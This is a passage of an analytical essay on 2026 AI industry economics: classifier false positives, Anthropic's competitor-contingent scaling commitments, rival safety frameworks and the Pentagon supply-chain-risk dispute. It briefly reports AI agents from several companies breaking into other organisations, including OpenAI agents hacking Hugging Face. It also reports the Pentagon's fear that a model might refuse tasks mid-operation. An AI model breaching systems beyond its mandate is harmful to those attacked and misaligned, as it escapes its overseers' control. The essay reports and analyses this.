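Anthropic narrowed the biology filters first. On 7 August it announced an update that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Users could now ask Fable 5 to explain a lab result or help them study for an exam. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, so Fable 5 remained of little use for professional biology research, although the fallback model was by then the stronger Opus 5.

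The cyber filters improved in September with Fable 5.1, and Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of this reduction came from a rule change rather than more accurate filtering. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for software vulnerabilities, which is close to the kind of help that caused the trouble in June, but not to write code to exploit them. The 60% figure is also relative to "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which may mean the stricter ones from July, so some of the reduction may only undo that tightening.

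Neither percentage shows how many harmless requests the classifiers still block. If they had intervened in 5% of sessions, a 60% cut would leave 2%. But a security engineer who had faced interventions in half of sessions would still face them in 20%, enough to make someone look for another supplier.

Some customers pay for requests that the filters block by mistake. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before any answer appears, to make it expensive to probe the safeguards. It doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked at that stage. Anthropic says its false positive rates are lowest in the categories where it charges.

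Anthropic also relaxed its rule on data retention. At launch, anyone who used Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. ARC Prize, which runs well-known reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations because it would have had to hand over its secret questions. From September, eligible business customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention while Anthropic prepared a new system in which customers store the data themselves. Anthropic developed that system with more than 100 customers, which suggests the old rule had been losing it business.

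### Full access for selected users

A classifier receives the request but not the person's licence or contract. Anthropic therefore offers some customers weaker filters once it has checked who they are and what they do. It has one programme for cybersecurity and another, developed with the US government, for the life sciences. These programmes reduce the burden of false positives on the people most affected, but those people have to apply and wait. A large hospital group can assign someone to the paperwork more easily than a lone researcher can.

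OpenAI divides its customers in a similar way. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to The Free Press Journal. OpenAI reserves the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, and plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. The June order did not bind OpenAI. The company had its own reasons to restrict Astra's cyber abilities, which it had rated at the highest risk level in its safety framework, but it had also seen what happened to Anthropic.

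Because the two companies have similar restrictions, users have less reason to switch between them. A penetration tester who leaves Claude because of its filters will also face restrictions at OpenAI, and may get less help there, since Anthropic's fallback at least provides an answer from a weaker model. The companies didn't need a law to protect them from losing users to each other in this way, but the protection lasts only as long as both keep their filters and no comparable model is available without them.

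Selective access can also affect competition between the companies' customers. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it was available only to American organisations, though Anthropic was working with the government to add foreign ones. Until that happens, an approved security firm in Boston can use a better tool than its competitor in Berlin, however careful the Berlin firm is.

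## Safety commitments that depend on what competitors do

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop building and releasing more powerful AI models whenever its safety measures weren't ready for them. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with competitor-contingent commitments, promises to take a safety measure only if rivals' position or conduct meets a stated condition. The change fits the arithmetic of the two-firm example, but the example left out the problem that somebody has to decide whether rivals meet the condition.

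### The original promise and its replacement

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of AI capability and the protections that each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put the next level's protections in place in time. The 2025 text of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model only if the model's abilities were well short of the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place.

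Even then, a footnote in force from October 2024 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The plans include keeping its existing filters against weapons requests and publishing a risk report every three to six months. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them alone. Purnell reported in *Anthropic adds caveat to AI safety policy in race against rivals* that the company would no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant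 lead.

Anthropic argues in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the danger to society depends on all AI developers together. If one developer pauses to add safeguards while others carry on with weak ones, the company says, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In Polborn's model, one player's caution protects nobody from a reckless rival, which supports this argument. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, however, a credible commitment to caution slows the other firms, so a firm that announces it won't pause alone gives up that influence.

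Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore based the policy change on a forecast, without an example of a careful firm that had paused and fallen behind.

The company was close to facing further requirements under the old rules when it rewrote them. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. The timing makes the change look convenient, although a company also has the most reason to re-examine a rule when it is about to apply.

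### When Anthropic must slow down

The commitments that depend on what competitors do are in Appendix A of the policy. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, two of the three concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.

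Anthropic also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. If the effective computing power behind AI models normally grows ninefold in a year, at double speed it would grow 81-fold, the same as in two normal years.

| Commitment | What has to be true | What Anthropic must then do |
|---|---|---|
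| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and release as needed until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
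| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safety measure, which Anthropic could add at comparable or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and OpenAI is two months behind. The commitment for a company in the lead doesn't apply, because a competitor will soon have such a model too. It also doesn't apply if Anthropic can't tell how far behind OpenAI is, since the evidence has to be clear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If so, this commitment will seldom apply. The appendix doesn't define "soon" or "significant" numerically.

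Suppose four competitors have highly capable models and three of them have contained the risk. The commitment doesn't require Anthropic to match those three, because the fourth hasn't contained it.

Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may pause in such a case, but Anthropic hasn't promised to do so.

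The matching commitment would be more useful if other companies adopted it too. Suppose two firms, A and B, have both adopted it. If A makes its safety case first, B has to match it, so A has less reason to fear losing customers to a less careful B. But neither firm has to go first, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model neither wants to. With three firms, B wouldn't have to match A's caution until C was careful as well.

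### Copying a competitor's safety measure

General upleveling is the only one of the three commitments that a single competitor can trigger, whether or not anyone has a highly capable model. Suppose OpenAI develops a filter that blocks far more requests for help with biological weapons than Anthropic's does, and running it adds 1% to the cost of each answer. If OpenAI publishes the method and Anthropic can also run it for about 1%, Anthropic has to make a serious effort to catch up. If the filter relies on hardware that Anthropic lacks and would add 10% to its costs, Anthropic does not have to make that effort, even if the added safety would be worth the 10%.

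The commitment therefore excludes safety capabilities until their owner shares them, because rivals by definition can't match them at the same cost. Even with the licence in the earlier example, B's cost per customer was four and a half times A's. B's cost would be comparable only if A gave the method away or charged very little for it. A competitor that wanted to hold Anthropic to this commitment would have to give up most of the royalties on its method.

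Safety practices can also spread without any commitment. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This would make safety an advantage in hiring, but he names no company or practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much such practices matter to them.

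### Clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's appendix adds to the company's safety commitments when its rivals are behind or are careful about safety. In 2025, three other companies had clauses that could reduce their own commitments when rivals were careless or equally capable.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company lower its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. That last condition limited how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards, but it offered little protection if the other developer had almost none.

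Google DeepMind set a vaguer condition. In its Frontier Safety Framework, it described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It didn't specify how many others would have to do so, or who would decide.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework had a similar effect, although it had no clause about competitors' safeguards. Meta reserved its highest risk category for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a competitor had already released a model that could enable the same attack, Meta's model might no longer count as uniquely enabling it.

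All three texts predate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, so they show how such clauses work but may not match each company's current rules.

Anthropic can also cite the risk that others create to justify going ahead. If it relies heavily on that argument, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. This procedure is stricter than Google DeepMind's, but OpenAI's 2025 text set a firmer limit on the outcome.

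### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the technology blog Tech Trenches, objects that the safest commitment in the industry didn't last once it became a disadvantage. The blog accepts that Anthropic's reasoning was sound, but argues that this is more worrying than if the company had lied, because any other voluntary promise could end the same way.

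Defenders dispute what the old promise was. In comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one person pointed out that an early explanation of such commitments discussed escape clauses and relied mainly on government action. Another replied that the same explanation referred to delaying AI development "if needed", and that it would be odd to think this applied only if other developers delayed too.

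The 2024 footnote supports the defenders on one point, since Anthropic's promise to pause already depended partly on what its rivals did. But that promise was to pause by default, with an exception if a competitor was reckless. Anthropic now promises to pause only in special cases, so the critics are right that it gave up something substantial.

Amodei has answered broader criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, by listing decisions that lost Anthropic money or slowed it down. They include its support for California's SB 53, its strict biology filters and its delay of the Mythos model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that the sacrifices were substantial but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions. The list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts a disadvantage for safety, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would keep a promise to do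 so.

### Who decides whether the conditions hold

Anthropic judges for itself whether its models are highly capable, how large its lead is and whether its rivals' safety arguments are strong. The chief executive and one other official make the final decision on each risk report. Anthropic acknowledges in Appendix A that it often won't have enough information about competitors and will have to use its best judgment.

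Its threshold for automated research shows how much can depend on that judgment. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) says that METR, an outside evaluator with access to the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

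METR's own estimate from benchmark scores was a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*), so a careful assessor could have defended either answer.

On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, hadn't met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because one statement is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall rate of progress.

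Anthropic can also change the threshold. It revised the definition in April and again in July. Since July, AI that only keeps progress from slowing down no longer meets the threshold, however much slower progress would be without it. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway acceleration. The narrower definition may serve that purpose better, but it also means the company's commitments apply in fewer cases.

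Employees and outside reviewers have some ways to check these decisions. At least 200 employees receive each complete risk report, and Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a heavily redacted report covers highly capable models. METR's public disagreement shows that such a review can be more than a formality. But Anthropic kept METR from publishing some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. By withholding it to protect its lead, Anthropic makes it harder for outsiders to check promises that depend on that lead.

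After the November announcement, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. On the public evidence, neither commitment to delay seems to apply. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a Google manager said in September that his company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. One remark proves little, but it makes it harder for Anthropic to claim clear evidence that no competitor will soon reach that stage. It also emerged over the summer that AI models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had broken into other organisations, which would make it difficult to argue that every competitor could contain catastrophic risk.

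### What the delays of 2026 cost

Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Competitors don't seem to have overtaken it in that time, since none of them was selling an unfiltered equal to Fable 5 in June.

Investors weren't put off either. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in a February funding round and $965 billion in the one it announced on 28 May. Investors were valuing the whole company, though, so the rise doesn't show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing. Measuring the lost sales would require knowing what customers would have paid for Mythos in those four months and how many of them bought another Claude model instead.

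On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Its competitors kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, judging by a headline listed alongside Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

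If GPT-6.2 replaced the shelved model, customers waited about seven weeks. How much OpenAI lost in that time is unknown, because GPT-6.1 never went on sale and customers could still use the earlier Astra. The halt may also have reassured some businesses about OpenAI's judgment or alarmed them about its models.

The other companies' launches are evidence that OpenAI's restraint didn't stop its rivals. They don't show that any rival sped up to take advantage of it, since Google and Anthropic may have set their dates before September. If a rival had slowed down, it would also be hard to attribute that to OpenAI's example, because the summer's break-ins gave all of these companies a reason to be careful.

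Anthropic's next delay is a better test, since Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens already moved. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and said it would wait 14 days before using each new one to help develop more capable successors.

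Nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because the company is the only source for both the original and new dates. Tech Trenches raises this objection but believes there was some delay, since Anthropic had disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A legal filing is more likely than an essay to convince competitors, but it doesn't let them see whether training has quietly resumed.

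How much such a delay hurts a company depends partly on what it postpones. Holding back a release can cost the company sales without slowing its research much, because its own researchers can still use the model. METR found that unreleased models accounted for much of the acceleration at Anthropic. Postponing pretraining slows the research itself. At twice the old pace, six weeks of research produces about as much progress as three months did before, although the actual loss from a delay should be smaller because other research continues.

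In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Amodei mentioned "costly delays" in his essay, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but the news reports give no amount. The share price is not a reliable measure of the cost either. It rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy the stock.

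Some critics think the six-week delay is far too short to matter. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. On that view, the delay is mainly useful if it persuades others to slow down too.

At the beginning of December, it was too early to tell whether OpenAI and Google had responded to the postponement. Both had launched models after the prospectus disclosed it, but they would have trained those models before the disclosure. Any response would first affect when they start training their next models, and companies rarely publish those dates.

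## Anthropic and the Pentagon: what a firm's limits on use cost it and gained it

In the same week of February 2026 that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, it refused to lift two limits on the US military's use of Claude. The Defense Department then labelled the company a supply chain risk and made a deal with OpenAI. The dispute shows how one very large buyer reacted to a supplier's safety limits, but other buyers' reactions are much harder to determine.

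### What each side wanted

Under a contract signed in July 2025, Claude became the first frontier AI model approved for the government's classified networks, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect*. The contract excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. From September 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except these two.

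Anthropic's chief executive gave his reasons the day before the Pentagon's deadline. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but he considered current AI too unreliable for them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to make it more reliable.

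The government held that the law, not a contractor, should set the limits on military AI. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department would reject AI models with "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications" (quoted in Hendrix, *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later argued that many of the department's suppliers develop weapons, so a tool they can't use for that work is of little use to them. He said Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). These limits are much broader than the two Anthropic describes, so Michael may have meant the terms that applied before Anthropic made its concessions.

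The Pentagon also worried that Claude might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. This worry applies even if Anthropic acts in good faith, because a commander can't easily predict what a model will refuse, and the company that trains it can change what it refuses. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

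Before the deadline, the Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a security risk and to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to force it to remove its limits on Claude's use. Amodei called these threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. But the two can be consistent, since a buyer has most reason to worry about a supplier's limits when it can't do without the product.

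### What the designation barred

The government took several overlapping measures, and the courts have treated them differently.

| Measure | What it barred | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's order of 27 February | Use of Anthropic's products by any federal agency, after a phase-out of up to six months | Ruled unlawful in August |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors | Any business between defence contractors and Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military | Ruled unlawful in August |
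| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Purchases of Anthropic's products for national security systems | Struck down in August |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Use of Anthropic's products by the Pentagon, and by contractors in their work for it | Upheld in September |

The difference between the second and fourth rows matters most to Anthropic's business. Suppose an aircraft maker has 10,000 engineers, and 2,000 of them work on Pentagon projects. Under Hegseth's ban, it couldn't buy Claude for anyone, but under the designation that survives, it can still buy Claude for the other 8,000. Anthropic took this narrower view from the start, and in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) it told the vast majority of its customers that the designation did not affect them. But the aircraft maker may not want to run two AI systems and make sure that engineers on Pentagon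 projects don't use Claude. If it chooses one system for everybody, Anthropic still loses all 10,000 users.

### Why two courts reached different results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's evidence "slim". Lin found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government, and that this violated the company's right to free speech. Gellis and Masnick's *supply chain risk* reports that she also found the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before it acted.

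The federal appeals court in Washington was less sympathetic, and in April it refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's need to choose its suppliers in wartime, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse tasks the department thought the contract allowed. The majority didn't doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns a supplier's actions, regardless of its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

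Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her distinction makes commercial sense because a buyer can plan for a limit in the contract by buying a second product for the excluded tasks, which it can't do for hidden sabotage. Amodei had accepted that the Pentagon could choose other suppliers, and the lawsuits were about whether it could also stop its contractors from choosing Anthropic.

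On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could be applied to every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Michael said Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk.

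If the ruling stands, safety limits could become a greater disadvantage for Anthropic's rivals too. Any developer that trains its model to refuse certain military tasks could face the same charge, even if it announced those limits before signing the contract.

### OpenAI's deal and its limits

OpenAI and the Pentagon announced their deal within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI says it has limits too, so this may not be a simple case of a firm with limits losing business to one without them. Its contracts prohibit the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or for high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI set out these limits in a statement of principles in July.

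There are several possible reasons why the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what it had refused from Anthropic. OpenAI's limits may be weaker in practice. For example, a ban on directing autonomous weapons might still allow a model to analyse images for a weapon that another system directs. The contracts may let the Pentagon decide what counts as surveillance. Or the limits may be much the same, and the Pentagon may have objected mainly to Anthropic's public defiance. Lin's finding that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic supports this last explanation but doesn't rule out the others. The full contracts would help settle the question, especially any clauses on who interprets the limits and what happens when a model refuses.

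The Pentagon took months to replace Claude. The military used it to support operations in the Iran war even after talks with Anthropic had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker. In September the Pentagon was still preparing to move its last classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). This dependence could have given Anthropic some leverage, but the company chose not to use it because Amodei had promised not to disrupt military operations and had offered the models at nominal cost during the transition.

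### What Anthropic lost

The direct loss was small. Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. That would be less than $46 million of the company's 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion, and less than $332 million of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Both figures include civilian agencies, so the Pentagon's share was smaller. Anthropic may have lost more by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which Amodei says cost it several hundred million dollars.

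Anthropic has put the total cost of the blacklisting much higher, at billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Since government contracts are so small, most of that would have to come from commercial customers or from contracts Anthropic had expected to win. Losses that large are possible if many companies reacted like the hypothetical aircraft maker. But Anthropic was trying to persuade a court that it had suffered serious harm, so it had a reason to choose a high estimate.

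Anthropic's prospectus for investors is more cautious, warning that the company "may experience material revenue losses" from the dispute. Customers might also delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Companies have a legal incentive to list everything that could go wrong, so these warnings don't show that any of it happened.

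Investors did not treat the dispute as ruinous. Anthropic's shares went on sale at $83 and closed their first day, 19 November, at $97.17, which valued the company at almost $2 trillion. They fell below $88 before trading opened the next morning, around the time of Michael's remarks. New shares often swing this much, so the timing is poor evidence that his remarks caused the fall.

### Whether the dispute won customers

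Anthropic grew quickly after its break with the Pentagon. Its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.56 billion in the second. By September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. Any business Anthropic lost in the dispute was therefore too small to stop its growth.

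The revenue figures don't show that the dispute attracted customers, because revenue was growing about as fast before the dispute became public. Revenue rose by 1,089% in 2025 and by about 1,200% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Claude also improved greatly during those nine months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Fable 5 in June, and businesses were buying AI models mainly for programming and other paid work. New customers may have come because they admired Anthropic's stand, because they needed a better coding tool, or for both reasons.

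Even an effect worth hundreds of millions of dollars would be hard to detect in these totals. Suppose the dispute raised second-quarter revenue by 5%, or about $550 million. That is more than Anthropic could have earned from all its government contracts in the first nine months of the year, yet without it, revenue would still have grown by 133% from the first quarter instead of 144%. An equally large loss would be just as hard to detect. Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, but it would also be wrong to attribute the slowdown to the dispute.

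Daily subscription data would provide a better test of how consumers reacted. Neither Claude nor ChatGPT changed much in the few days after 27 February, so a sudden shift in new and cancelled subscriptions would probably be a reaction to the news. Downloads are a weaker measure because the apps are free, so someone can install one in protest and never pay for it. Researchers would also need to know how many of the new subscribers were still paying six months later.

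Large companies take longer to change suppliers, so a test of their response should compare groups of companies. If the designation drove business away, defence contractors should have increased their spending on Claude less than similar manufacturers without Pentagon contracts. If Anthropic's principles attracted business, Anthropic's share of AI spending should have risen among companies with no Pentagon dealings, after allowing for new models and prices.

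### Limits that any rival can copy or drop

Rivals can copy a limit on use more easily than a safety capability. OpenAI can forbid autonomous weapons by adding a sentence to its contract, and can delete that sentence the next year. Anthropic can't charge rivals for using the idea, and thinking of it first gives Anthropic no technical lead. If customers did reward the limit, rivals could adopt it almost immediately.

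One example of a safety capability would be a method that made AI reliable enough to distinguish soldiers from civilians in battle. A rival couldn't match that by changing its terms. A military buyer might pay for it, since misidentification can kill its own troops. Amodei offered to work towards such a capability through joint research. That research would not have addressed his other limit, on mass surveillance, because better technology would make surveillance more effective and therefore more worrying.

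Enforcing a limit requires some technical skill, since a model has to recognise forbidden requests. That skill counted against Anthropic in this dispute, because the appeals court cited the restrictions built into Claude as a reason to consider the company a risk. The Pentagon might have seen a firm as a safer supplier if it had written the same limit into its contract but could not enforce it.

The government remained interested in what only Anthropic could provide. In May, Michael described its cybersecurity model, Mythos, as "a separate national security moment" because it could find and fix software flaws. On 1 December Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to approved US public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Some organisations in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 confirmed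 flaws between April and July, although Anthropic didn't say how serious they were or how many had been fixed. These customers' interest in Mythos's performance shows that a capable product can preserve a firm's access to some government customers despite an unpopular limit, but it doesn't show that the limit helped to sell the product.

### What buyers will pay for

"Safety" can mean both that a product works reliably for its buyer and that it is less likely to harm other people. Suppose an AI system's errors cost the company that uses it $40,000 a year and cost outsiders another $40,000. A safer model would halve both costs for an extra $30,000 a year. It would prevent $40,000 of losses in total, but the company would save only $20,000, so it wouldn't buy the safer model.

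If all $80,000 of harm fell on the company, the safer model would save it $40,000 and be worth buying. But the company must also be able to tell that the model is safer. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the seller's claim is true, its expected saving is back to $20,000.

The earlier cases mostly fit this pattern. Large building contractors buy SawStop's saws because an injured worker costs them money. OpenAI's watermark surveys found wide support for a detection tool, but also found that many users didn't want their own text marked. People can support protecting the public and still not want that protection in the product they use, so asking customers whether they care about AI safety is a poor test. A better survey would have business buyers choose between models that differ in price, accuracy and risk to outsiders, and would show which claims an independent tester had confirmed.

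Anthropic's two limits mainly protect people who aren't its customers. A bank that uses Claude to write software doesn't get better software when Anthropic refuses to help build autonomous weapons. But the bank might take the refusal as evidence that Anthropic would also keep its promises about the bank's data, and that evidence is more convincing because Anthropic gave up government contracts to keep its word. The bank could also worry that a supplier with strong principles will one day object to how the bank uses Claude, or provoke the government into disrupting its service.

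### Whether there is a race to the top

Anthropic has long said it hopes to start a "race to the top", in which its safety practices help it succeed and so pressure rivals to adopt them. For this to work, customers, employees or regulators must reward the safer firm, and rivals must then copy the practice itself, not just its description. If both happen, the practice spreads, though the first firm loses its advantage.

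The Pentagon case gives little support to the first step where customers are concerned. The one buyer whose reaction is clear punished Anthropic severely, and the effect on other buyers is unknown. The evidence on employees is somewhat better. In its opening brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) lists OpenAI employees among those who supported its request to suspend the designation. A company that competes for scarce researchers has reason to care what they think, and Amodei claims that rivals adopt Anthropic's practices when they lose recruits over them. But employees give up much less by signing a brief than by changing jobs.

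OpenAI's limits are the best evidence for the second step. OpenAI had just won a customer from Anthropic and had a strong commercial reason to offer fewer restrictions, yet it published bans on the same two uses. Pressure from its staff or the public may have contributed. OpenAI may also have wanted these limits all along, in which case Anthropic's example made no difference. If the bans are weaker than they sound, OpenAI gained a reputation for restraint like Anthropic's while giving up less.

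Critics of the race-to-the-top argument can point to Anthropic's own conduct. Three days before Trump's order, it weakened its promise to pause development because it feared that less careful rivals would carry on. A company that expected rivals to follow its example would have had less reason to do this. The decision is easier to reconcile with Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on use if one compares what it stood to lose. Government contracts were a small part of its revenue, though it couldn't have known how far the retaliation would go, while a pause could have made it lose its position in the industry. Competition may therefore spread safety practices that do little harm to a firm's business and still erode those that threaten it.

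Even practices that burden a firm little protect the public only if enough firms adopt them. The Pentagon needs just one capable supplier for each task, so Anthropic's refusal does not prevent AI-driven surveillance if another developer with a good enough model agrees to provide it. OpenAI's limits will not be fully tested until the Pentagon asks for something they exclude and another company is ready to provide it.

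## When leading AI companies ask for binding rules

A company that worries about losing customers to less careful rivals can ask the government to impose the same rules on all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026. They may have wanted a way out of a race that neither could safely leave on its own, or, as market leaders, they may have wanted protection just as cheaper competitors were catching up.

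### What the companies asked for

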